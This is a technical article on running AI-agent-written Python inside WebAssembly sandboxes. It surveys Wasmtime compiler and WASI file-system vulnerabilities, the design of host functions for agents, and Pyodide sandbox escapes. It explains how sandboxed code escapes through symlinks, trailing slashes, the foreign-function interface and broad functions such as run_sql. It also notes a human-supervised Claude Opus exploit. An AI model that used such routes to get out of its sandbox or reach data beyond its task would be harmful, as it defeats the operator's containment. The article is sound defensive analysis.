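The remaining bugs found in the search are of moderate or low severity. A panic in the table means Wasmtime detects an impossible state and aborts, which can crash the whole host application.

| CVE | Severity | Where | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-34941 | 6.9 | Strings | Checked a length in the wrong unit | Host reads past the guest's memory |
| 2026-35186 | 6.1 | Winch | Treated a 32-bit result as a 64-bit one | Small leak of host data if front guard pages are off |
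| 2026-35195 | 6.1 | Strings | Did not check an address that a guest supplied | Host writes outside the guest's memory, or crashes |
| 2026-34942 | 5.9 | Strings | Checked alignment incorrectly | Panic |
| 2026-34946 | 5.9 | Winch | Used an outdated numbering of tables | Panic |
| 2026-34943 | 5.6 | Sets of flags | Rejected extra bits instead of ignoring them | Panic |
| 2026-34944 | 4.1 | Cranelift on x86-64 | Loaded 8 bytes too many | Crash under unusual settings |
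| 2026-34945 | 2.3 | Winch | Mistranslated the size of a 64-bit table | Leak from the host's stack |
| 2026-34988 | 2.3 | Memory reuse | Used two different tests for page protection | Leak from an earlier guest |

CVE-2026-34946 shows a drawback of maintaining two compilers. A developer reorganised how compiled code refers to tables but, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34946*, forgot to update Winch to match.

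NVD's *CVE-2026-24116 Detail* describes the same mistake as Cranelift's extra 8-byte load, but in a different floating-point instruction. Wasmtime fixed that bug a few releases earlier. In both cases, the guest could not see the extra data without another bug.

The three string bugs are in Wasmtime's implementation of the Component Model, a standard that lets WebAssembly programs in different languages exchange strings and other structured values. Two programs may store text in different encodings, so Wasmtime converts strings passed between them. It does this with the host's access to memory, so a mistake in the conversion can bypass the guest's bounds checks.

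In CVE-2026-34941, Wasmtime treated a string's length in UTF-16 code units as its length in bytes. Each code unit takes two bytes, so a string of 100 units takes 200 bytes, but Wasmtime only checked for 100 bytes of room. If the string started 150 bytes before the end of the guest's memory, it would pass the check, and the host would read 50 bytes past the end.

CVE-2026-35195 is a bug in how Wasmtime converted strings passed between components. Wasmtime had the receiving guest allocate space for the converted text, then wrote to the address the guest returned without checking it. The write could land up to 4 GiB from the start of linear memory. By default Wasmtime reserves that whole range, so the write hits an unmapped page and the process aborts. If a host reserves less memory and removes the guard pages, the write could instead overwrite the host's data or another guest's. A single Python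 interpreter that exchanges no strings with other components never runs this conversion.

Memory reuse matters more for an agent service. Wasmtime's pooling allocator assigns new guests memory from a fixed number of ready slots, so a service can discard an interpreter after each task with little overhead. Under the unusual settings already described, CVE-2026-34988 could leave one guest's data in a slot for the next guest.

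The allocator had failed in similar ways before. GitLab lists a 2022 bug in which a new guest could see the previous guest's initial memory contents, and RustSec rates its severity as high. In another 2022 bug, when a host limited guests to zero pages of memory, the allocator produced a layout without the page protection the compiler relied on. The compiler and the allocator each depend on guarantees from the other, and a change to either can break those guarantees.

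### Proving that the rules are correct

Cranelift translates WebAssembly into its own intermediate form, then applies rules to choose machine instructions. A simple rule replaces the rotation of a 64-bit number with ARM's rotate instruction. More complicated rules combine several operations into one instruction, as the faulty rules of 2023 and 2026 did.

In 2024 Alexa VanHattum, Fraser Brown and colleagues, including Fallin, published Crocus, a tool that tries to prove each rule correct. It turns both sides of a rule into formulas about bits and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for an input on which the two sides differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule is correct for every value of the size checked. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. In the invented example, it might return item number 32, where one side gives address 0 and the other gives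 256.

Crocus has no built-in definitions of what instructions mean, so researchers have to describe the small operations that make up the rules. A mistake in a description can make a proof worthless. Later work has focused on tying these descriptions to processors' real instruction definitions.

According to Fallin, the method reproduced the 2023 escape and found other errors, including some in unusual cases of division. But it covers only one stage of Cranelift. A separate checker tests the stage that assigns registers, while errors can also occur in the translation into the intermediate form, the optimiser and the code that connects the stages.

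The Bytecode Alliance lists Cranelift's formal verification among Wasmtime's existing security practices, but in April 2026 the formal model was missing a change made in version 32.0.0 to the rule behind CVE-2026-34971. When the developers updated the formal model, the solver reported the same bug that the language models had found. The Bytecode Alliance concluded that verification has to be part of Cranelift's normal development, and it is working to run the proofs automatically whenever someone changes a rule.

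### What testing had missed

The other main defence is fuzzing, or testing with random programs. Wasmtime requires continuous fuzzing for its best-supported features where applicable, and relies on Google's OSS-Fuzz service for it. OSS-Fuzz has no ARM machines, so neither Cranelift nor Winch had continuous fuzzing on ARM, although developers occasionally ran the tests there when they changed the relevant code.

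Both critical bugs had their confirmed effects on ARM. The Bytecode Alliance says it does not know whether the missing continuous fuzzing would have caught them. That caution seems right, because the Cranelift bug appeared only when 64-bit memories were in use and Spectre protection was off. A fuzzer would have had to try that combination as well as the right instruction sequence.

The connection is clearer for strings. Wasmtime's fuzzing checked that valid strings arrived correctly, but never sent invalid ones. The developers think a test with invalid strings could have found all three string bugs. They also say such tests are much harder to write in general. A tester can check a valid program by comparing Wasmtime's answer with another runtime's, but has to know exactly where and how an invalid program should fail.

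In April the Bytecode Alliance planned to find ARM machines for continuous fuzzing and to test more invalid programs. It also wants model-assisted searches to continue and will require one before it gives any new feature the highest level of support.

### Checking the machine code afterwards

Another way to deal with compiler errors is to check the machine code after compilation. If a small, separate checker can prove that every load and store stays inside the sandbox, an error in the much larger compiler can no longer let the program escape through memory, and at worst causes the checker to reject it.

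VeriWasm, the checker built for the older Lucet runtime, labels what each register holds, such as "the start of linear memory" or "a number below 4 GiB". It accepts a load if the address is the sum of a register with the first label and a register with the second. After the 2021 escape, Fallin built a prototype checker for Wasmtime that handled one memory with guard regions, but it made compilation 30% slower.

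Wasmtime's explicit comparisons are much harder to check. In the simplest possible example, which Fallin works through in a GitHub issue (as cfallin), the overflow check, the comparison and the conditional move are separate instructions, and the checker has to recognise that together they make the load safe. If a guest has several memories, the same index may have been compared with several lengths, and the checker has to track them all. The checker's work can grow with the square of the program's size.

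Fallin tried about four designs that failed on this problem. His next idea was to have Cranelift keep each bounds check together as a single operation until the end, so that the checker can recognise it. Cranelift also attaches a note to each value, such as "this number is below 4 GiB", and the checker only has to confirm that each note follows from the previous ones. The finished part, which covers memories with guard regions, added 1% to compilation time.

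That part would not have caught CVE-2026-34971, which occurs only with explicit comparisons. A design built on Cranelift's notes also doesn't help with Winch. Another developer, Martin Fink, replied to Fallin's issue with his own checker, which handles both kinds of memory and detects the 2023 bug if someone reintroduces it. He called the code hacky and said its performance needed work.

The checker's speed matters less for model-written Python than for most uses of Wasmtime, because a service could compile its interpreter once and check the compiled code before deployment. Even a very slow checker would then add nothing to the time a user waits.

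### The bugs published in October 2026

The record since April does not suggest that the search found every compiler error in Wasmtime. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance*, which collects entries from the US vulnerability database, lists two more Cranelift escapes dated 23 October 2026. Both work with the default compiler, and neither entry mentions an unusual setting.

CVE-2026-115889 affects every processor type. While compiling a function, Cranelift numbers each intermediate value and packs these numbers into a limited space. If a function was large enough or specially constructed, a number could silently overflow, and Cranelift would then use the wrong value. Almost any part of the compiled function could be wrong as a result, so the consequences are hard to bound. Version 43.0.0 had already fixed the bug before the April release, but the older 36 series, which the project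 still maintained, remained vulnerable until 36.0.19. According to the version range in the CVE entry, a host that installed 42.0.2 in April to get that month's fixes still had this bug.

CVE-2026-115893 affects the instruction that jumps to one of several targets on 64-bit ARM. With more than roughly a quarter of a million targets, Cranelift could send a branch to the wrong place and let the guest jump into other code. Versions 36.0.19, 48.0.7 and 49.0.4 fix the bug. The 36 series is older than the April search, so the faulty code was almost certainly there when the agents examined Cranelift on ARM, and they missed it.

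Another October entry, CVE-2026-115384, is a bug in the runtime. Wasmtime did not check the result type of certain asynchronous callbacks in the Component Model, so a malicious guest could write about 16 KB over the host's stack. This could crash the host or let the guest escape. The bug first appeared in version 39.0.0, and versions 48.0.4 and 49.0.2 fix it.

By mid-November, stack.watch had counted 65 vulnerabilities in Bytecode Alliance software for 2026, compared with six for 2025. The count includes another WebAssembly runtime, and many of the entries describe crashes or excessive memory use. The rise is probably due more to better searching than to worse programming, especially since some of the bugs were years old. It is still uncomfortable for someone choosing a sandbox, because it means the low counts of earlier years were a poor guide to how many bugs there were.

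### How often did the defaults fail?

Since 2023, Wasmtime's two compilers have had at least five errors that could expose the host, and three of them worked under default settings.

| CVE | Compiler and processor | Default settings exposed? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-26489 | Cranelift, x86-64 | Yes | 2023 releases |
| 2026-34971 | Cranelift, 64-bit ARM | No | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| 2026-34987 | Winch, confirmed on 64-bit ARM | No | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
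| 2026-115889 | Cranelift, any processor | Yes | 36.0.19, 43.0.0 |
| 2026-115893 | Cranelift, 64-bit ARM | Yes | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 |

No published description of these bugs mentions a real attack. Docker Scout lists no known exploit for the Winch bug and gives it an EPSS score of 0.00058. EPSS is an automated estimate of the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days, in this case about 1 in 1,700. The absence of known attacks is only partly reassuring, because a guest could read a password from the host's memory without anyone noticing.

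For model-written Python, how the code arrives matters more than these counts. To exploit most of these bugs, an attacker needs a module with a particular sequence of WebAssembly instructions or an extremely large function. In the Wasmtime stack, the attacker can supply only Python text, which Wasmtime never compiles. Even an attacker who has taken over the interpreter's linear memory cannot add instructions to its machine code.

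This protection is incomplete. If the compiled interpreter contains a faulty instruction sequence, Python code may be able to trigger the fault by passing it particular numbers, and the 2021 crashes show that ordinary programs can contain such sequences. The protection also disappears if the service lets an agent upload compiled WebAssembly packages. An attacker who must find a usable fault in one fixed interpreter still has a much harder task than one who can write the whole module.

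### Pyodide and V8

An attacker in Pyodide doesn't have this difficulty. Python code there can run JavaScript, which can make V8 compile a new WebAssembly module at any time, so the attacker can choose the exact instructions that V8 compiles. An error in V8 could also let the attacker's code bypass Deno's permission flags, because Deno enforces them in the same process.

V8 has two WebAssembly compilers. Liftoff compiles quickly so that a program can start, and Turboshaft later produces faster code for frequently run functions. In CVE-2026-5873, Liftoff included the necessary bounds checks, but Turboshaft wrongly removed some of them as unnecessary. A guest could then read and write outside its linear memory. Google received the report on 25 March 2026 and fixed the bug in Chrome 147.

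A fix in Chrome doesn't reach other software that contains V8 until its developers ship a newer copy. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix's public source code to learn what was wrong. In *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, the security company Hacktron listed the versions of Chrome's engine in desktop applications on one machine. The current version was 147, but Claude Desktop had 146, Notion 144, Cursor 142, Discord 138 and Slack 132.

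Hacktron's researcher used Claude Opus to produce a working exploit that combined this bug with another against Discord's outdated engine. The work took about 20 hours of human supervision and cost $2,283 in model fees. This is one person's account of one success, and the model failed many times along the way. But the price is low enough that an operator shouldn't assume an old V8 bug is too expensive for attackers to exploit.

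Node.js and Deno also include their own copies of V8, so whoever runs Pyodide on a server has to follow their security releases and restart the service with each new version. Chrome runs V8 in the renderer processes that handle web pages, and a sandbox around each process normally confines an attacker who escapes from V8. Discord's main window had no such sandbox, and a Deno process on a server has none unless the operator puts it in a container or a virtual machine.

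## What can the program reach through the functions its host supplies?

Even a perfect compiler would not limit what a guest does with the functions its host supplies. A compiler bug is a separate risk, because it lets the guest reach something the host never gave it.

### A guest with no imports

A module that imports nothing can only compute. The host can, for example, copy sales figures into the module's linear memory, call one of its functions and read back the totals.

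Some useful code needs only the text its host passes to it. Willison wants Datasette, his software for exploring and publishing databases, to fetch data from an approved address on a schedule, reformat it with a little custom code and insert the result into a table. Datasette could do the fetching and inserting itself, so the custom code would need only the fetched text. The worst that code could do to the database is supply bad rows.

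A Python interpreter needs more from its host. CPython loads its standard library from files, uses random numbers when it starts and prints through an output stream, so it normally runs with a set of WASI functions.

### Handles instead of names

On an ordinary operating system, a program can try to open any file by its full path, and the kernel checks whether the user who started the program has permission. If an application can read the database password, every program it starts under the same account can read it too.

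WASI controls a guest's access through handles. A handle is a number that refers to an entry in a table the host keeps for that guest. Suppose the host opens the folder `/srv/jobs/812`, which contains `sales.csv`, and enters it in the table as handle 3. The guest can now request `sales.csv` relative to handle 3. If it requests something relative to handle 9, which isn't in the table, the host returns an error. No WASI function accepts a full path on the host, so the guest has no direct way to name `/srv/secrets`. Security researchers call this kind of handle a capability, because holding it gives the guest access.

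Python code still uses ordinary paths, because the C library inside the interpreter translates them. If handle 3 is mapped to `/data`, for example, the library turns `/data/sales.csv` into handle 3 plus `sales.csv`. If the program tries to open `/etc/passwd`, the library finds no matching directory, and the call fails before it reaches the host. This translation adds no security, because code that has taken over the interpreter can skip the library, so the host has to check every handle and path itself.

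Bugs can also affect the host's table of handles. WASI 0.1 has a function, `fd_renumber`, that moves a handle to a different number. *Wasmtime CLI is vulnerable to host panic through its fd_renumber function*, an entry in the Julia language's advisory database, describes a 2025 bug that let a guest crash the host. Wasmtime versions 24.0.4, 33.0.2 and 34.0.2 fix it. In a 2026 bug in the same function, Wasmtime updated the table the guest sees but not the one underneath it, so the host never closed the replaced file, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package*. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0182* (2026) rates the severity of that leak at only 2.3. Neither bug gave a guest access to another file.

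### Components and WASI 0.3

WASI 0.1 represents every kind of handle as a plain integer. WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, is built on the Component Model. A component contains one or more modules and declares its imports as functions with detailed types. Handles also have types, so the runtime rejects a network socket where a function takes a file. Components share no memory, so the runtime copies strings between them. It does this with the conversion code that had three bugs in April 2026. A developer could put the Python interpreter in one component and a PDF reader in another, and give file access only to the PDF reader.

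WASI 0.3, released in June 2026, changed how guests wait for slow operations but kept the same capability rules. In WASI 0.2, a component waiting for both a file and a web reply passes a list of the two to a polling function. Each component does its own waiting, which makes it hard to combine several that are all busy. WASI 0.3 uses asynchronous functions, streams and futures built into the Component Model, so the runtime can do the waiting for all the components. A stream delivers a series of values over time, and a future delivers one.

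stack.watch lists at least 14 vulnerabilities that first appear in Wasmtime 46.0.0, which came out at about the same time as WASI 0.3. Most involve asynchronous calls, streams or the new interfaces. None is a sandbox escape, but eleven can crash the host. In one of the others, CVE-2026-115391, the host copied however much data the guest offered to write.

This kind of excessive memory use was already a known problem for host functions. In February 2026 Wasmtime added settings that limit what WASI functions allocate for a guest, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2026). Version 42.0.0 gives these settings defaults that the developers consider reasonable, but the fixes for older versions do not. An application whose interpreter uses only WASI 0.1 has no reason to supply the 0.3 functions.

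### Why paths are hard to confine

No path may lead outside a preopened directory. The host can easily reject a path that uses `..` to climb above the directory, but symbolic links are harder to check. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the operating system follows when it reaches the link. If the spreadsheet folder contains a link called `latest` that points to `/srv/secrets`, then `latest/keys.txt` leads outside the folder, although the text of the path doesn't show it. A link can be present even if the guest didn't create it, for instance because it was in an archive that the application unpacked.

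The host therefore has to follow the path one part at a time, read each link and check where it leads. Even then, another process could replace a directory with a link after the host checks it and before the host opens the file. Linux 5.6, released in 2020, added a system call, `openat2`, that avoids this by letting the host tell the kernel to open a path only if no step leaves the starting directory. Where this call is missing, Wasmtime depends on cap-std, a Rust library that follows the path itself.

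That library mishandled paths ending in a slash on macOS and on Linux kernels without `openat2`. A trailing slash means the name must refer to a directory, so the operating system follows a link there even if the call was meant to stop at the link. According to stack.watch, a guest with write access to any shared directory could read and write every file that the host process could. A guest with read-only access could read files outside that directory if a suitable link already existed.

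RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8. The advisory had the number RUSTSEC-2026-0269 by the end of August, and the flaw received the number CVE-2026-115392 in October. An undated copy of Debian's *TEMP-0000000-DA2DA0* lists Wasmtime 26.0.1 in Debian's "trixie" release as vulnerable. The package is vulnerable, but trixie's standard kernel has `openat2`, so most machines that run it were probably not exposed.

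Go's `os.Root`, which confines file access to one directory, had almost the same bug. OSV's *GO-2026-4970* (2026), published in July, reports that on Unix systems `os.Root` followed a link out of the directory if the path ended in a slash.

In October, after Wasmtime's August fix, RustSec recorded another high-severity sandbox escape, this time in renaming. Wasmtime put a trailing slash back onto the name of the item to be renamed. If that item was a symbolic link, macOS and FreeBSD followed the link instead of renaming it, so a guest with write access could move directories from elsewhere on the host into its own sandbox.

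On Windows, some special filenames, such as COM1, refer to a device in every folder, so opening one may reach a modem or a printer. Wasmtime blocked the usual names but missed variants written with superscript digits, according to Julia's *Wasmtime doesn't fully sandbox all the Windows device filenames*. A guest with access to any directory could use them, and there was no workaround. GCVE's *GHSA-C2F5-JXJV-2HH8* (2024) dates the advisory to 5 November 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *Wasmtime doesn't fully sandbox all the Windows device filenames* lists it as low severity. On 20 November 2026, RustSec recorded a high-severity Windows bug in which a path with a drive letter inside it could reach outside the sandbox.

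Wasmer, another WebAssembly runtime, had a simpler flaw in 2024. If the shared directory already contained a link that pointed outside, a guest could follow the link by requesting certain rights when it opened the file. GCVE's *GHSA-55F3-3QVG-8PV5* (2024) notes that Wasmtime blocked the same request. Chainguard's *CGA-vc44-q5p6-vgwv* gives a severity of only 2.9, although the guest could read files outside its directory, as in the Wasmtime flaw rated 8.8. The need for an existing link justifies part of the gap. But the scores are a poor basis for comparing the two runtimes, because they come from different versions of the rating system and the Wasmer score assumes a local attacker and a small loss of data.

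### Operations that write without asking to write

A host can attach permissions to a preopened directory. In Wasmtime, one set covers the directory itself, including whether the guest may create, rename or delete entries, and another covers reading and writing the files inside. To protect the original spreadsheet, an application would leave out permission to write files.

Until May 2026, a guest could still empty the file by opening it with the truncate option, which cuts a file's length to zero. Wasmtime opened the file for writing in this case but did not record that the guest had requested write access. The permission check that followed relied on this record, so it allowed the request. CIRCL's *GHSA-2R75-CXRJ-CMPH* (2026) shows that the fix was a single line.

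OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5. The flaw affected only hosts that let the guest change the directory but not write to its files. Such a guest could normally delete or rename the spreadsheet anyway, so the score overstates how much the bug added. Wasmtime's command-line program was unaffected, but only because it always grants full file permissions. Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, announced the fix one day before its release and delayed version 45.0.0 to include it.

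A related flaw followed a month later. A hard link is a second name for an existing file, so a change made through either name changes the same file. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026) explains that when a guest created a hard link or renamed a file, Wasmtime checked the directory permissions but did not compare the file permissions at the source and destination. A guest could therefore link a read-only file into a directory where it was allowed to write files, and overwrite it there. The flaw affected all three versions of WASI. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0188* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 June and rates the flaw 6.5.

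This is a problem for a careful developer, who might share one directory for input and another for output. Wasmtime did check directory permissions, so an input directory that the guest could not change at all was probably safe. The sensible setting for the spreadsheet's folder is therefore read-only for both the directory and its files.

| Flaw | First recorded | Severity | Hosts exposed | Fixed in |
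|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasmer follows links, CVE-2024-38358 | June 2024 | 2.9 | Shared directory contains a link to the outside | Wasmer 4.3.2 |
| Device names, CVE-2024-51745 | November 2024 | Low | Windows, any shared directory | 24.0.2, 25.0.3, 26.0.1 |
| Truncation, CVE-2026-47261 | May 2026 | 7.5 | Directory changeable, files read-only | 24.0.9, 36.0.10, 44.0.2 |
| Hard links and renames, CVE-2026-58494 | June 2026 | 6.5 | Read-only files alongside a writable directory | 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3, 46.0.1 |
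| Trailing slashes, CVE-2026-115392 | August 2026 | 8.8 | macOS, Linux without `openat2` | 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3, 47.0.4 |
| Renaming links, CVE-2026-118688 | October 2026 | High | macOS, FreeBSD | 36.0.18, 48.0.6, 49.0.3 |

A service on Wasmtime's 36 series needed four upgrades between May and October for these file-system bugs alone. The two trailing-slash escapes did not affect up-to-date Linux servers, though, and the other two bugs from that period required particular permissions.

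A fixed interpreter protects less against file-system bugs than against compiler bugs. File-system bugs depend on the requests the guest makes, and Python code can open, link and rename files through the standard library.

The most reliable defence is to share no directory. For the monthly totals, the application can read the spreadsheet itself and pass the contents to the interpreter as input. Developers can pack CPython's standard library into the module or share it from a read-only directory that contains nothing else.

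### Functions written for agents

WASI's functions at least have many users and a team that publishes advisories. An agent usually also needs functions that its developer writes, such as one that queries the company's database.

Suppose the sales are in a database that also holds a table of passwords and the records of 400 customers. The agent is working for customer 17. The developer supplies a function called `run_sql`, which accepts any query and runs it with the application's database account.

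The guest writes a 60-byte query at address 2,000 of its linear memory and calls `run_sql` with the address and length. The host checks that bytes 2,000 to 2,059 lie inside the guest's memory, copies the query out and sends it to the database. It then checks that the returned rows fit in the space the guest has set aside and copies them in. Every memory access is within bounds, but if the query selected customer 18's sales, the guest now has them. Even a mathematical proof that the guest cannot access memory outside its own would not prevent this, because the host fetched the data and copied it in.

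Suppose the developer instead supplies `monthly_sales`, which accepts only a number from 1 to 12. The host takes the customer's identity from the login session, puts it and the month into a fixed query, and returns the rows. A hostile program that calls this function with all 12 numbers gets only customer 17's sales. Any other number produces an error.

A function called `read_table` falls between the two, and its safety depends on how the host uses the table name the guest passes. If the host looks the name up in a list of permitted tables, the function is narrow. If the host pastes the name into the text of a query, a guest can pass SQL in place of the name, which makes `read_table` as broad as `run_sql`.

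| Function | What the guest supplies | What a hostile guest can get |
|---|---|---|
| `run_sql` | Any query | Everything the application's database account can read or change |
| `read_table`, checked against a list | A permitted name | The whole of each listed table |
| `monthly_sales` | A number from 1 to 12 | One customer's sales |

Narrow functions limit the questions an agent can answer. If the user asks for sales by region and the developer provided only monthly figures, the agent can't answer. A developer who wants that flexibility can keep `run_sql` but connect it to a separate database account with read-only access to customer 17's rows and nothing else. The database then enforces the limit, so `run_sql` can't return any other data.

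The same reasoning explains why Pyodide makes a weak boundary on a server: its link to JavaScript works like one very broad host function.

### The confused deputy

`run_sql` does what its developer wrote it to do. A different problem arises when the guest gets a function with a sensible purpose to use the host's access for something else. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. He described a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user, who had no permission to write to the protected folder, gave it the name of the billing file there, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

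An agent's `save_report` function can fail in the same way. If the guest supplies a file name and the host writes the file with its own access, the guest could name the application's configuration file. Checking the name helps, but has all the path problems already described. It is safer for the guest to pass a handle from its own table and for the host to write through that handle, because the guest then can't use the function to write to a file that the guest couldn't have written to itself.

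In 2026, Wasmtime's HTTP function had a flaw that could let a guest reach servers its host had forbidden. Wasmtime checked the server's name against the host's policy, but it did not check that the path, which the guest supplied separately, was really a path. A guest could supply a complete web address instead, and Wasmtime sent it unchanged to the permitted server. Most servers would reject or ignore the address, but if the permitted server was a proxy, it might forward the request to that address.

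stack.watch lists this bug as CVE-2026-119130, with fixes in versions 36.0.18, 48.0.6 and 49.0.3. RustSec rates it low, which is reasonable because it needs a proxy of that kind. Some companies do route all outgoing traffic through one, however, and for them the policy could fail completely.

In CVE-2026-126410, Wasmtime did its policy check and sent the network message in separate steps, so a guest could change the destination in between and send data to an address from which it was only supposed to receive. Versions 48.0.8, 49.0.5 and 50.0.1 fix the bug, which RustSec rates as medium severity.

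### TOOLPRO and its single function

TOOLPRO, a research system from Peking University, gives the guest exactly one function. Liu, Li and colleagues built it mainly for speed (*Beyond Static Endpoints*, 2026). To change ten records, an agent normally asks the model what to do, sends one request, shows the model the reply and repeats the cycle. With TOOLPRO, the model writes one program for the whole job and sends it to the server that holds the records.

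The server rewrites the Rust program into a restricted form without threads, file access or networking, compiles it to WebAssembly and runs it in Wasmtime. Its only import is a function named CALL, which takes the name of a service operation, its arguments and a label, READ or WRITE. The host compares the label with its own record of what the operation does, then makes the request itself.

Because every request passes through CALL, the host can also handle programs that fail halfway. Suppose a program crashes after uploading six of ten files. The server repairs the program and runs it again from the start, which could duplicate the six uploads. To prevent this, the host keeps a log of completed writes. When the repaired program requests the same six uploads, the host returns the logged results and sends only the remaining four to the service. The host sends reads to the service every time.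 If the repaired program changes the arguments or order of writes that have already happened, TOOLPRO falls back to making one request at a time.

Liu and colleagues prove that this performs each completed write at most once, as long as the program follows those rules. The proof doesn't cover a write that the service carries out but whose reply never arrives. In that case the log has no result to return, and the service itself has to detect the repeated request.

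The experiments used three open-source applications: Memos for notes, Directus for databases and MinIO for file storage. In the main tests, the client was in Beijing and the server in Sydney. The largest gains came in four harder tasks that the researchers added:

| Measure | Requests one at a time | TOOLPRO |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, three tasks | 30.16 s | 17.91 s |
| Accuracy, three tasks | 0.60 | 0.93 |
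| Time, task across two services | 52.68 s | 24.54 s |
| Accuracy, task across two services | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the task across two services, TOOLPRO also cut the client's traffic by 96.1%. The accuracy figures come from few runs. If this task had the usual five runs, accuracies of 0.20 and 0.80 would mean one and four successes.

Writing and compiling a program takes about 12.7 seconds for a ten-step job in Memos. The program saves nine rounds of network delay and model decisions, so it is faster only if each round takes more than about 1.4 seconds. TOOLPRO makes this comparison before each job and chooses the method with the shorter estimated time. In a test with eight steps and a network delay of 1 millisecond, single requests took 14.50 seconds and a program took 15.51. With a delay of 2 seconds, single requests took 30.50 seconds and a program took 17.51.

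None of these experiments tested containment. A single import is easy to check and log, but the guest's reach depends on which operations CALL accepts. If one of them is `run_sql`, the guest can again reach the whole database. The READ label doesn't protect secrecy either, because it also covers reading another customer's sales.

TOOLPRO also lacks the protection of a fixed interpreter, because each program becomes a new WebAssembly module. The Rust compiler runs before the WebAssembly sandbox exists, so the rewriting step has to remove Rust features that read files during compilation.

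### micropython-wasm

Willison's MicroPython sandbox, micropython-wasm, keeps the interpreter fixed and lets each application choose its host functions. He wants sandboxed code to communicate only through a layer he fully controls. The module's 78 lines of C pass calls from MicroPython to functions that the developer has registered in ordinary Python.

The original WebAssembly build could only start the interpreter, run one piece of code and stop. Willison keeps it running between an agent's steps by starting it in a separate thread with a small loop. The loop calls one host function to take each new piece of code from a queue, runs the code, then calls another host function to report the request number and that the code has finished. The runtime handles the whole session as one long call into the guest.

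Hostile code can affect later steps of a session without corrupting memory. If planted instructions in the first step replace a helper function, the second step will use the replacement, which can call whatever host functions the session offers. This is another reason to start a new session for each customer.

Willison complains that many sandbox projects carry warnings that nobody actively maintains them, and finds it "deeply ironic" that he has now added one of his own. He uses his package himself, but hopes that companies with professional security teams will build and publish their own versions of Python in WebAssembly.

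## Why did Pyodide sandboxes fail in seven products?

Pyodide comes with a large set of functions from Emscripten, some of which run any JavaScript they receive, whereas a developer who embeds an interpreter in Wasmtime decides which host functions it can call. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, two researchers from the security company Cyera presented a study of seven products that ran Python in Pyodide. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) reports that Python code could escape Pyodide in all seven.

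In the escapes described, the Python code called functions that Pyodide's build had left accessible to it. None of the escapes needed a compiler bug or broke out of linear memory.

### How Pyodide is built

Pyodide's copy of CPython and the JavaScript that Emscripten generates around it both run in a JavaScript engine. The program containing the engine, such as a browser, Node.js or Deno, has all the real access to files, the network and other processes.

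Suppose the monthly-totals program opens `sales.csv`. CPython calls the C library's function for opening files, which Emscripten implements partly in JavaScript. The JavaScript looks up the name in a virtual file system, normally a collection of JavaScript objects in memory. The folders the program sees, such as `/home` and `/tmp`, exist only there. The program can read `sales.csv` if the application has copied it into this file system, but gets an error if it tries to open a file that exists only on the server's disk.

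This isolates ordinary Python code well. But Emscripten's developers wrote the virtual file system to give C programs files to work with, and it doesn't restrict the JavaScript around it. In Node.js, that JavaScript can open the server's real files. Pyodide's changelog shows that the project added experimental support for Node.js along with file systems that connect Python to real folders on the host.

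JavaScript can read and write all of Pyodide's linear memory, because Emscripten uses that memory to pass data back and forth. Emscripten also gives C programs functions that run a string as JavaScript code. A programmer porting a game to the web might use one to change the page title. Emscripten includes these functions by default, so they are present even in products that don't need them. Pyodide adds a documented Python module that lets Python code use JavaScript objects almost as if they were Python objects.

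A Python interpreter built for WASI also needs outside functions, but the application supplies each one on the interpreter's list of imports. If none of them runs code on the host, Python code can't either, short of a bug in the runtime or in a host function. Pyodide's WebAssembly module has a list of imports too, but Emscripten's JavaScript fills it in automatically, and the developer may never look at it. Tokarev and Pearl point out that an application can embed Pyodide with two lines of code, which is a large part of its appeal, but the developer then doesn't control which functions the guest gets.

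### What the products blocked

Most of these developers knew that Python could reach JavaScript, and they tried to block that access from within Python. Tokarev and Pearl describe the usual method as a denylist. Before running the code, the product blocked the modules that start other programs and the module that links Python to JavaScript. The researchers say all seven products had some restriction of this kind, although their descriptions of stlite and cibuildwheel mention none.

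The lists did not account for Python's foreign-function interface, a part of the standard library that lets Python code call compiled C functions directly. In Pyodide, these are the functions compiled into the WebAssembly module, including Emscripten's functions for running JavaScript. Python code could therefore bypass the blocked module by calling one of Emscripten's functions. The interface was available in every configuration the researchers tested.

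The same interface would do much less harm in a WASI interpreter, where it could reach only functions already inside the sandbox and the imports the host had supplied. Code that has taken over the interpreter can call those anyway. In Pyodide, the interface lets code do anything the JavaScript process can do.

A longer denylist would not have been enough, because running Python code can follow references from almost any object to others, and some of those lead to the built-in functions that import modules. A product can hide the import function from the user's code, but the interpreter still needs it and keeps it in memory. The available routes change with the version of Python and the modules the application has loaded, so blocking one known route does not show that the others are blocked.

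Python developers had met this problem before WebAssembly existed. pysandbox tried to restrict untrusted code from within the standard interpreter. Healey's *Running Untrusted Python Code* quotes pysandbox's developer, who eventually concluded that "putting a sandbox in CPython is the wrong design". Compiling CPython to WebAssembly protects the host's memory from the interpreter, but it doesn't strengthen restrictions inside the interpreter.

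Terrarium, from the AI company Cohere, ran Python written by users or models. It went further than a list of imports by giving Pyodide a restricted set of JavaScript objects in place of the usual ones. Tokarev and Pearl reported two flaws. One involved JavaScript's inheritance, which links each object to others that it takes properties from, so code with one harmless object can sometimes follow the links to a powerful one. The other was the foreign-function interface, which never used the restricted objects. Cohere fixed only the first flaw, in version 1.0.1, and then archived the project, so every version remains vulnerable.

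### The seven products

| Product | JavaScript host | What an escape reached | CVE and score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
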